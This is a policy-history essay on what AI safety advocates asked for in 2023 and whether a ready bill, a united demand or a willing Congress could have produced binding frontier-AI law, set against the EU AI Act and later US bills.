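Some of Leicht's later arguments help the critics. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) explains why experts had such influence in 2023. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it, so safety advocates could offer their policy ideas along with the explanation. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly before founding the British institute and hosting the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and many saw safety as a Biden-era cause.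 If advocates had unusual access in 2023 that they couldn't expect to get back, what they asked for matters a great deal.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht also says it's bad politics to call AI the riskiest technology ever and then propose minimal rules, because a politician who takes up a huge problem wants a solution of matching size. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI could agree, but Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough to write the larger solution.

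Leicht's reply also has a timing problem, because much of its evidence comes from the 2024 fight over SB 1047, while the critics mostly complain about 2023. The movement may have asked for too little when attention was at its height and for too much once opponents were ready. The reply refutes the charge only if an earlier push would have met similar resistance.

Leicht names two conditions that would defeat or weaken his argument. If 2023 was the only chance, he says, advocates should have gone further "all in". His case for waiting is also less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without smaller accidents as warnings.

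The evidence supports him fairly well on whether there would be another chance. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted in January that a brief window would open in Congress after the midterm elections and close as the presidential primaries approached in late 2027. Congress has several frontier AI bills before it as that window approaches, though it may pass none of them.

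His views on sudden jumps have become less favourable to his argument. In February 2025 he wrote that the first AI safety accident might be a catastrophe. In the ChinaTalk interview of August 2026 he said that few scenarios would produce a smooth series of growing warnings, and that safety policy should come before the worst loss-of-control scenarios. He still thinks officials can adopt useful measures without a mass campaign. But if he's right about the warnings, waiting for clearer dangers was riskier than he acknowledged in his 2024 essay.

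### Cowen's view that little was lost

The economist Tyler Cowen agreed that the movement had failed in Washington but saw no cause for panic. He declared the movement dead in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, which he introduced on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024).

Cowen's main evidence was a 20-page plan for AI from a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The group had spent almost a year consulting people. *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the plan as putting off regulation while urging the government to spend billions. He concluded that lawmakers would rather accept the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI without an American counterweight.

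He thought this was mostly fine. In the column, which The Irish Times also ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he argued that nobody could have solved the safety problems of computers or the printing press in advance, and that people dealt with problems as they arose. He expected AI companies to make their systems safer by releasing and improving them. He added that stock markets were reaching new highs, which he wouldn't expect if the end of the world were near. Daron Acemoglu, a leading economist who had signed the pause letter, had also just published a model in which AI raised world output only modestly.

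Cowen denies the fifth premise more completely than Barnett does, because Barnett expected the missing law to come later, while Cowen thought AI could become safer without it.

His evidence about catastrophe is thin. Share prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction because investors can't collect on a bet that everyone will die, and a forecast of modest growth is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. The comparison with the printing press works only if people survive the early mistakes, an assumption that Wildeford's dam example challenges.

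Cowen also declared the movement dead too soon. Within days, the blogger Zvi (2024) wrote in *AI #65* that such a claim had rarely been worse timed, and several states have since passed frontier AI laws. Cowen was right about Congress for the next two and a half years, but that doesn't show its inaction was harmless.

### Where the positions differ

The critics, Wildeford, Barnett, Leicht and Cowen disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, which the history of 2023 can't settle. Evidence can help with these questions:

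1. What did safety advocates ask for in 2023? Their letters, testimony and proposals can show whether they sought binding law or accepted promises.
2. Did anyone have a usable bill when attention peaked? If so, the claim that the movement was unprepared becomes weaker.
3. Could Congress have passed a binding law in 2023? Serious sponsors and a plausible route to enough votes would count against the view that nothing was on offer.
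4. Did company scaling policies speed up regulation or delay it? Wildeford's account predicts that statutes will borrow from them. The critics' account predicts that companies and officials will cite them as a reason to wait.
5. Did the push for early regulation create the industry's opposition? If companies were already lobbying hard against binding rules in 2023, Leicht's explanation loses much of its force.
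6. Would more allies have helped? Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that other causes would take over a mass movement, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way to win.
7. Would governments have accepted binding commitments at the international summits? The negotiating positions of the United States and China matter most here.
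8. Did the defeat of SB 1047 set back later laws or prepare the way for them? The later bills' contents and supporters can help to answer this.
9. Was 2023 the only good chance? A strong federal law in 2027 would suggest that it wasn't, although the years without one could still prove costly.

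## What safety advocates asked for in 2023

Safety advocates' best-known demands in 2023 went well beyond promises, but they differed. Advocates variously wanted AI companies to stop for six months, stop indefinitely, apply for a licence or follow rules the companies had written themselves.

### From a worldwide halt to company rules

In its pause letter of March, the Future of Life Institute first asked AI companies for a six-month halt that outsiders could verify and that covered "all key actors". If the companies didn't quickly agree, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the halt, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Much of the letter was a request for binding law, though people remember it for the pause. Its list for governments was longer and included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large concentrations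 of computing power, and liability for harm from AI.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. The institute admitted that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. Few people at the leading AI companies signed the letter, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and no government imposed a pause.

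Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought six months was far too short. In a TIME article that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every sale of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

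Readers of the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, argued about how extreme this was. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they make up a large part of the AI safety movement. One reader compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, since a country that flagrantly broke that ban might also face military action. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Unlike China, though, neither of those countries had nuclear weapons.

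PauseAI also wanted governments to agree to an indefinite global pause. Holly Elmore, the founder of its US branch, stressed in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2025) that the group doesn't advocate unilateral pauses.

In May, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate a licensing system that would have let development continue, with an agency that could revoke the licence of a company that broke the safety rules. Later that month, he and two colleagues proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Roose reported. Licensing had support outside the industry too. Academic researchers were working out how it might operate. In October, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in an open letter that called for licensing and set out three specific policies for the United States.

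Anthropic's scaling policy of that September placed duties on nobody except Anthropic.

| Demand | Who would have had to act | Who would have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | Companies training models more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, with outside verification; governments if the companies refused |
| Indefinite worldwide halt (Yudkowsky) | All developers, including governments and armies, and owners of large computing clusters | Governments, by tracking chips and, if necessary, by force |
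| Indefinite global pause (PauseAI) | Frontier developers everywhere | Governments, under an international agreement |
| Licensing (Altman and others) | Developers of the largest models | A government agency |
| Scaling policy (Anthropic, later OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | The company that wrote it | The same company |

Only the scaling policies left governments out altogether. This counts against the third premise of the charge, that the movement as a whole chose or accepted less than binding law. It may still be true of those who worked on scaling policies. It may also be true of everyone else in a weaker sense, because publishing an open letter takes much less work than getting a bill through a committee.

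### A statement without a policy

The extinction statement of 30 May was the movement's greatest success at getting people to agree in public. In 22 words, the signatories said that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", without mentioning a law, a pause, a regulator or anything companies should do differently.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, left these things out on purpose. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the remedies. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the signatories kept to 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

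The list of signatories supports this. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had advised the Future of Life Institute on the text of the pause letter. They now signed alongside Altman, whose company the letter had been meant to stop, and each of the three could do so without giving up any part of his own programme.

The statement succeeded in getting attention. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". Earlier that spring, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction from AI. When a reporter raised the subject again after the statement, nobody laughed, according to *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*. Rishi Sunak shared the statement and replied that his government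 was "looking very carefully at this", the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported.

Sunak's reply also shows the weakness of the approach. He could welcome the statement without promising anything because it contained no specific request. Hendrycks was probably right that 30 policies would have been too many, but he could have included one. A sentence in favour of licensing would have shown whether the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would publicly support the same rule. It would also have lost the statement some signatories and perhaps much of its press coverage. About a week later, the centre backed some specific measures, such as making developers legally liable for harm from their systems, but without the 350 signatures.

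### The pause debate of September 2023

The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, held that September, included a call for a global stop and an anonymous AI company researcher's case for "conditional pauses", which are roughly what a company commits to in a scaling policy. Nearly everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous. Yet the organisers couldn't find anybody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one. One participant concluded that the letter was a compromise, and that people had signed it to show support for some other position. Most also expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, in which case the pause would have changed little.

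Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the most detailed case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thought it "highly unlikely that we could achieve international consensus", because each country would gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. If only a few Western countries paused, research would move to places with looser rules. She would have opposed even a successful global pause, since the institutions that enforced it might become a permanent tyranny.

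Supporters of a pause also wanted an international agreement, so they had to answer doubts about China. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with another contributor, David Manheim, that the goal should be "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations". Manheim pointed to treaties that had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and to the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals are poor comparisons, because countries gave up little by banning them. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they offered a huge military advantage and arms control still had some success, although several countries built them anyway. Another participant made the simpler point that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. Doubts about China were therefore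 no reason not to start negotiating.

Some opponents had the opposite worry, that a pause might last too long. One noted that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. He gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade without a fixed end date. That estimate is hard to reconcile with other opponents' claim that a pause was politically hopeless, so the opponents also disagreed about feasibility.

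The argument about unused computing power was that AI progress depends partly on chips, which would keep improving during a ban on training runs. This would create a hardware overhang, a stock of improvements that companies could use all at once when the ban ended. AI would then advance in a sudden jump that left researchers little time to find and correct faults. Belrose calculated that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty.

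Those numbers are a serious objection to a long halt that ends abruptly, but a weak one to the pause letter, because six months of progress at the same rate amounts to only about 15%. Belrose accepted that governments could reduce the jump by lifting a pause gradually, but she doubted that politicians would manage it. She also noted that neither the pause letter nor PauseAI's proposal covered research on new chips. Yudkowsky's plan dealt with the problem better in theory, since the cap on training would keep falling and the big clusters would stay closed, but it was much harder to get adopted.

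Forum readers had raised the question of credibility in March, when they discussed Yudkowsky's article. One expected that "we lose credibility" with people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another feared that people would stop listening if nothing terrible happened for a few years after the alarm. A third tested reactions by sending the article to four friends who had nothing to do with AI or effective altruism. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically. Another found the article overwrought but still wanted safeguards. Four people are too few to generalise from, but their reactions suggest that people can dislike an extreme argument and still move towards a moderate version of it.

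After the debate, Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected AI to be fairly easy to control opposed a pause. Belrose thought researchers were already making good progress on control and needed stronger models to test their ideas, so she believed a pause would make AI more dangerous. Better coordination couldn't have settled this disagreement, because the movement's members would have had to agree on how hard the technical problem was, which nobody knew.

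### What the division cost

If the division had done much harm in Congress, some lawmakers would probably have complained about it, but there is no well-known case of a lawmaker in 2023 losing interest because safety advocates made conflicting requests. Politicians objected to AI regulation for other reasons. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay about the lessons of a later AI bill, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's fear of falling behind China and JD Vance's complaint that regulation would protect established companies from new ones. It argues that such politicians saw the bill as ordinary business regulation rather than protection against extinction, and that diluting it further wouldn't have won them over. A united campaign for licensing would have faced the same two objections.

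However, campaigners for a complete stop complained in October 2023 that their opponents exploited the silence of other worried researchers, few of whom publicly called for a stop. This silence plausibly hurt the campaign for a stop, though the campaigners had an interest in recruiting those researchers.

The demands also overlapped, despite the quarrels. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's halt and a licensing system all required governments to know who was training the largest models and with how much computing power. Advocates could have jointly asked for a law requiring developers to report this first. President Biden included such a duty in his executive order that October, even though people disagreed about what should come next. But the movement never united behind a bill to make it permanent.

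Division among safety advocates may even have helped them. A movement's extreme wing can affect how its moderates fare, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect is negative when the extremists discredit everyone in the movement and positive when they make the moderates look reasonable. In the 1980s, Herbert Haines studied the American civil rights movement and found that outside donors gave more to moderate organisations as militant ones became prominent. Similarly, a senator who had read in March about a proposal for airstrikes on data centres might have found the idea of a licensing agency moderate in May.

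The order of events in 2023 fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well. GPT-4 came out the same month as the pause letter, and senators could have become worried by using it. Experimental evidence is also less encouraging than Haines's history. In online experiments in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics increased support for a movement's moderates, but a radical agenda didn't. Yudkowsky had a radical agenda but used a conventional tactic, writing a magazine article.

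A positive effect might not have helped the right moderates, either. According to the World Economic Forum article on the White House commitments, nobody had expected the pause to happen, and the letter's real purpose was to bring concerns about AI into the mainstream. If so, the letter succeeded, but the policy it helped in July was a set of voluntary promises. Compared with a halt, voluntary promises look even more reasonable than a licence does, and companies find them much easier to accept.

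The negative effect is also a risk. Transformer later reported that the man behind a violent attack had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI "unequivocally condemns" the attack, but opponents can still use it to discredit advocates of a pause. Nothing like this had happened in 2023, so it can't explain what the movement failed to win that year.

Blaming the movement as a whole for lacking a common demand makes little sense. No one had the authority to choose one, and Yudkowsky couldn't have endorsed Altman's proposed licence without abandoning his view that advanced AI would kill everyone. One forum reader predicted in March that so many people, from Geoffrey Hinton to Elon Musk, would soon be speaking about AI risk that a single message would be impossible, and didn't think anyone should try to impose one.

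But individual organisations could choose what to ask for. The Center for AI Safety had the attention of three chief executives in May and asked them to endorse a priority. The Future of Life Institute's letter, the most famous of the year, led with a pause, though hardly anyone thought that was the right policy, and even many signatories did not. The institute's licensing letter with Encode Justice shows that two groups with different concerns could agree on specific requests without common leadership, but they did not publish it until 25 October, more than five months after senators of both parties had spoken in favour of a licensing agency.

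## Whether a bill was ready when attention peaked

The safety movement had many policy ideas in 2023 but apparently no public bill for regulating frontier models, so at the time of the Senate hearing that May, advocates had no draft law to offer legislators. This gap is the basis of the complaint that the movement was unprepared. It also bears on the fourth premise of the charge, that better choices were available at the time.

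Proposals for a law can be more or less finished:

1. A **slogan** names a goal or a danger but gives nobody a duty. The extinction statement is an example.
2. A **white paper** explains which policies its authors want and why.
3. A **framework** is a short list of what a law should contain, often from legislators who hope to write it.
4. A **draft text** is a complete bill in legal language that no legislator has adopted yet.
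5. An **introduced bill** has a sponsor who has filed it.
6. A **bill with sponsors from both parties** has at least some chance of surviving a change of majority.

A legislator can file a draft text as it stands, but someone must first turn a slogan, white paper or framework into a bill. The scale measures how finished a proposal is, which has little to do with its quality.

### The documents of 2023 and 2024

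The Future of Life Institute followed its pause letter with *Policymaking in the Pause* in April 2023. The paper made seven recommendations, including mandatory outside audits, controls on access to computing power, and liability for harm. The same month, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, posted twelve policy ideas that he called tentative. They included a licence for developing frontier models and a way to shut down large training runs quickly.

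In July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which was more developed. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing.

In September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley released a one-page framework. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) reports that it called for an independent body to license "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", along with models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The framework also covered legal accountability, export restrictions, researchers' access to data and a public database of serious incidents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed it at a hearing, but *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, a Center for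 AI Safety newsletter, noted a week later that the details still needed work. It said the same of an intent bill in California, the forerunner of SB 1047.

Congress did have finished bills on other aspects of AI. Lenhart's inventory from October 2023 includes bipartisan bills for a national AI commission and for a study of AI's biological risks. It also includes a licensing bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, but the licences were for "dominant platforms", so a young company like Anthropic would probably not have needed one.

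| Date | Document | Step | Could a legislator have filed it as it stood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | *Policymaking in the Pause* | White paper | No. It has recommendations but no legal text. |
| April 2023 | Muehlhauser's twelve ideas | White paper, in outline | No. Each idea needed much more detail. |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | White paper | No. It discusses several ways to enforce the rules. |
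| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Framework | No. It gives no computing threshold, fines or budget. |
| November 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Bill with sponsors from both parties | Senators did file it, but it mainly covers how organisations use AI. |
| December 2023 | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced bill | House Democrats did file it, but it mainly covers disclosure. |
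| March 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill | Draft text | Yes. |
| April 2024 | Romney group's framework | Framework | No. It leaves open which agency would be in charge. |
| December 2024 | Romney group's bill | Bill with sponsors from both parties | Senators did file it. |
| April 2025 | Center for AI Policy's revised bill | Draft text | Yes. |

The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) shows that a bipartisan bill could make progress. It was introduced in November 2023, and the Senate printed a committee-approved version in December 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), about two weeks before the Congress ended and the bill died.

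The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, came closest to having a frontier bill ready in time. Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive, announced on 28 August that the group already had "proposed legislation" for hardware monitoring, licensing, strict liability and emergency shutdowns (Larsen 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*). He wanted to use "this policy window" and contrasted his group with organisations that were developing ideas and building influence for later. He also said the group was short of money. The group put its model bill online the following March, ten months after Altman's hearing.

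Larsen's announcement supports the fourth premise because it shows that someone in the movement saw the need for legal text during the window and was trying to write it. It also suggests that not everyone in the movement was negligent.

### What drafting settles

The people drafting a bill must decide things that a white paper can leave vague, most basically what the law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions based on technical inputs such as computation, measured capabilities, what people know about a model, or how a company deploys it. Each definition could cover different companies. Lenhart found that a Senate bill on labelling AI-generated content never defined "artificial intelligence", so it might have covered a phone that automatically corrects the lighting in a photo.

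In a list of measures for Congress, the Future of Life Institute proposed banning the training of models on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could also help someone do serious harm. A bill based on this broad request would have to specify which research it covers, or who decides.

Choosing an agency can be awkward. Congressional staff often asked the Center for AI Policy which department should house its proposed regulator. The group learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an obvious candidate, didn't regulate companies and didn't want to start. Even finished text can leave the agency unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes that one Senate bill required "the Director" to set up an AI institute without specifying which director. The term presumably meant the head of NIST, but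 another part of the bill used it for the head of the National Science Foundation.

Drafters also have to decide what the regulator can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal frameworks in 2026 that involve outside testing. A provision-by-provision analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework couldn't block a model's deployment. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. A senator could endorse "independent testing" without realizing that the two frameworks differ on the power to block deployment.

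Finally, a bill has to specify fines or prison terms and include enough detail for someone to estimate how many staff the government must hire. The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate with its revised bill (*Model Legislation*, 2025). The announcement of the 2024 version included a summary and an explainer, but no cost estimate.

### How the Center for AI Policy's bill would have worked

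The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with powers over hardware, permits and emergencies, according to the group's *Release* (2024). The bill sorts AI systems into tiers by how worrying they are, according to *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi's account of reading it. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts in the lowest tier and faces no restrictions.

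Suppose a company wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. As JOLT Digest explains, the amount of computation depends on the size of the model and of its training data, among other things. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two and then multiplies the result by six:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

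That is about six times the bill's threshold, so the model would start as "medium-concern". The example is realistic, because Meta released a Llama 3 model of about this size nine days after the group announced its bill.

Before training, the company would have to register its plan, including the model's purpose, the location and the maximum computation. It would then test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any benchmark named in the bill, it would become "high-concern", so the company would have to stop and report it.

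A high-concern model would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of its weights (the trained parameters) and deployment. Three randomly chosen officials would review each application, normally within 60 days. The company could appeal a refusal to a board and then to the courts.

Anyone who trained a frontier model after being refused a permit would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. But using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Zvi noticed that someone who expected a refusal might therefore do better not to apply. A white paper that recommends "appropriate penalties" is too vague to contain such a mistake or to help anyone find and fix it.

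The bill still left a lot undecided. The new agency would have had a year to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to write the rules for deploying them. The bill set no application fees and didn't specify how much each part of a company's safety plan would count towards a permit. Zvi worried that a company could spend a lot of money on a model without knowing what it needed to do to get approval.

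Publishing the text also gave opponents something to attack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read. He objected to a clause that would have let the agency bring back a rule Congress had rejected after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Zvi supported most of the bill but agreed that this clause should go. He also asked someone experienced in getting political work done to read the bill, and they thought it was professionally drafted and "a very good v1". Their main objection was to creating a new agency.

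The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version was narrower. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, which only a handful of companies could afford, and relied on independent auditors to check safeguards before the government issued a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Zvi had already thought the 10^24 threshold too low. The federal FRONTIER Act uses 10^26, as California does. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Act counts later substantial modifications as well as the original training run, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work.

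The group's first draft would therefore have needed substantial changes even if it had been available in May 2023. That's normal for a bill, and revising a text is easier than starting without one. But *Politico Pro*, as quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), reported in April 2024 that the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors".

### The orphaned policies

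Green-Lowe later listed eleven "orphaned" policies, meaning good ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to use:

- a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits
- a waiver so that companies could discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law
- strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it wasn't careless
- easier visas for AI researchers
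- compulsory insurance
- public grants for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of computing power
- limits on autonomous weapons
- industry standards
- access to models for outside researchers

He thought someone should at least have written a bill, letter or contract for each proposal. For instance, his group liked compulsory insurance but never worked out how much cover a developer should have to carry.

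One reader replied that the movement should have many more ideas than drafts, because policy work filters ideas in stages and some attractive ones turn out to be useless or harmful when examined. The reader was confident in only four of the eleven: the antitrust waiver, the hotline, monitoring of computing power and the profit-sharing promise, though the last didn't seem urgent. Green-Lowe accepted that the movement might reasonably have five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. He objected to putting five or ten times as much effort into ideas as into drafting, since having an idea should be quick and drafting it is the hard part.

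Green-Lowe makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but his list is weak evidence about 2023. Many of the policies on it don't need an act of Congress. For example, a company can promise to share its profits, and the Justice Department can write an antitrust waiver. Licensing, which senators were discussing in May 2023, is missing from the list because his own group had drafted it.

### Is text cheap?

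Each chamber of Congress has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' instructions into legal language. If Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted a licensing bill in September 2023, they wouldn't have needed a non-profit to write it. On this view, it hardly mattered that the movement had no bill text ready.

Green-Lowe partly agrees. He notes that a useful bill can be three pages long and that congressional lawyers will fix the formatting. He also praises a white paper that gave a budget, staff numbers, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of its work, because a legislator could hand it to the drafters. So the legal wording is easy to get, but the decisions behind it take time, and congressional lawyers don't make them.

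The Romney group took eight months to turn a framework into a bill. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework on AI and weapons of mass destruction that listed four options for the regulator: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new coordinating body or a new agency. In December they filed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which included detailed definitions of terms such as cloud-computing providers. By then Maggie Hassan had joined them and they had chosen Commerce, with a team of 50 technical experts, according to *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The Center for AI Policy called the act the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The Congress ended two weeks after the filing, and Romney retired.

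If the movement had worked through these choices before 2023, it might have saved a willing senator several months, which would have mattered in a short window. But it wouldn't have made an unwilling senator sponsor the bill. Blumenthal and Hawley had every drafter they needed and still filed no licensing bill in that Congress. More recent experience also suggests that a lack of draft text wasn't the main obstacle. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation and that Congress was considering many measures of its own. There was still no federal law in December.

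Perhaps the movement's bigger failure was not drafting a simple bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, as California and New York now do. Such a law doesn't need four kinds of permit or panels of officials. Anthropic published its scaling policy, an example of such a framework, in September 2023, so someone could have drafted a short federal bill that autumn requiring every frontier developer to publish and follow one. None of the federal documents in the table did this.

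### The European Union already had a bill

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. European lawmakers who became worried about general-purpose models therefore already had a bill to amend. The European Parliament added requirements for such models in June 2023.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and preferred codes of conduct. The Commission had presented a tiered approach, with heavier burdens on models with "high impact capabilities", and the final version also used tiers, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the act came into force in August 2024.

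Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, help the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

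The voluntary code of practice came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Some details of the act remain uncertain. LawAI warns that the duty to report incidents depends heavily on the definition of "serious incident". The act defines the term by the harm that results, so a dangerous near miss may not count.

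Having a bill already under way clearly helped Europe. The bill existed because the Commission had decided to regulate AI before the public was paying much attention, and most European governments accepted the idea. American advocates couldn't have created that kind of agreement by drafting a bill.

Advocates might still have found a bill to amend. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members routinely add unrelated measures to it. Lenhart observes that most provisions for task forces and reports become law as part of larger packages. A duty to report safety test results might have fitted into the defence bill that Congress passed in December 2023, but a new licensing agency almost certainly wouldn't have. Advocates would have needed a few pages of finished text by that summer, and the committee leaders who negotiate the bill would have had to accept it.

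## Whether Congress could have passed a binding law in 2023

Any AI bill introduced in 2023 had to pass the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Republicans controlled the House by 222 seats to 213, while Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House, so neither party could legislate alone. A bill introduced in 2023 could still pass in 2024, because bills stay alive until their Congress ends. But attention peaked in 2023, when it was hard to get anything through the House.

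### How a bill dies

Most bills in Congress fail without getting a vote. A new bill goes to a committee, where the chair decides whether to hold a hearing and let members vote on it. Neither chamber had a committee for AI, so several committees could claim the subject. Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, but a bill to license AI companies might well have gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz was the senior Republican. If a bill goes to two committees, either can stop it.

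After a bill leaves committee, the majority leader in the Senate or the speaker in the House decides whether it gets time on the floor. Senators can also hold up most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Democrats and their allies had 51 seats, so a contested bill needed at least nine Republicans. The House would also have had to pass the same text.

On 3 October 2023, eight House Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Speaker Kevin McCarthy, shortly after he had relied on Democratic votes to keep the government open. The House had no elected speaker for 22 days, until Republicans replaced him with Mike Johnson. The reason for McCarthy's removal was probably a bigger obstacle to an AI bill than the delay, which alone would hardly have doomed one. A bill to regulate AI companies would have needed many Democratic votes in the House, and Johnson had just seen that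 a speaker who relied on those votes could lose the job.

Congress enacted only 34 laws in 2023, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*. Two named veterans' clinics, three filled seats on the Smithsonian's board and one authorised a commemorative coin. National Archives records show that the second session added 240, for a total of 274. The previous Congress had enacted 362. By this measure, the 118th was by far the least productive Congress since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

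The raw count makes Congress look more paralyzed than it was, though. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, the political scientist Craig Volden points out that Congress also put about 200 bills inside larger packages in 2024, which brought it nearly level with the previous Congress. An AI bill with a sponsor in 2023 could therefore have become law in 2024, most likely as a short section of a larger package.

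### What happened to better-prepared technology bills

Counts of the laws Congress passes are a poor guide to the chances of a law that powerful companies might oppose, because they include laws about coins and clinics. Bills on children's online safety and privacy are a better comparison, since each had a text, sponsors from both parties and years of preparation.

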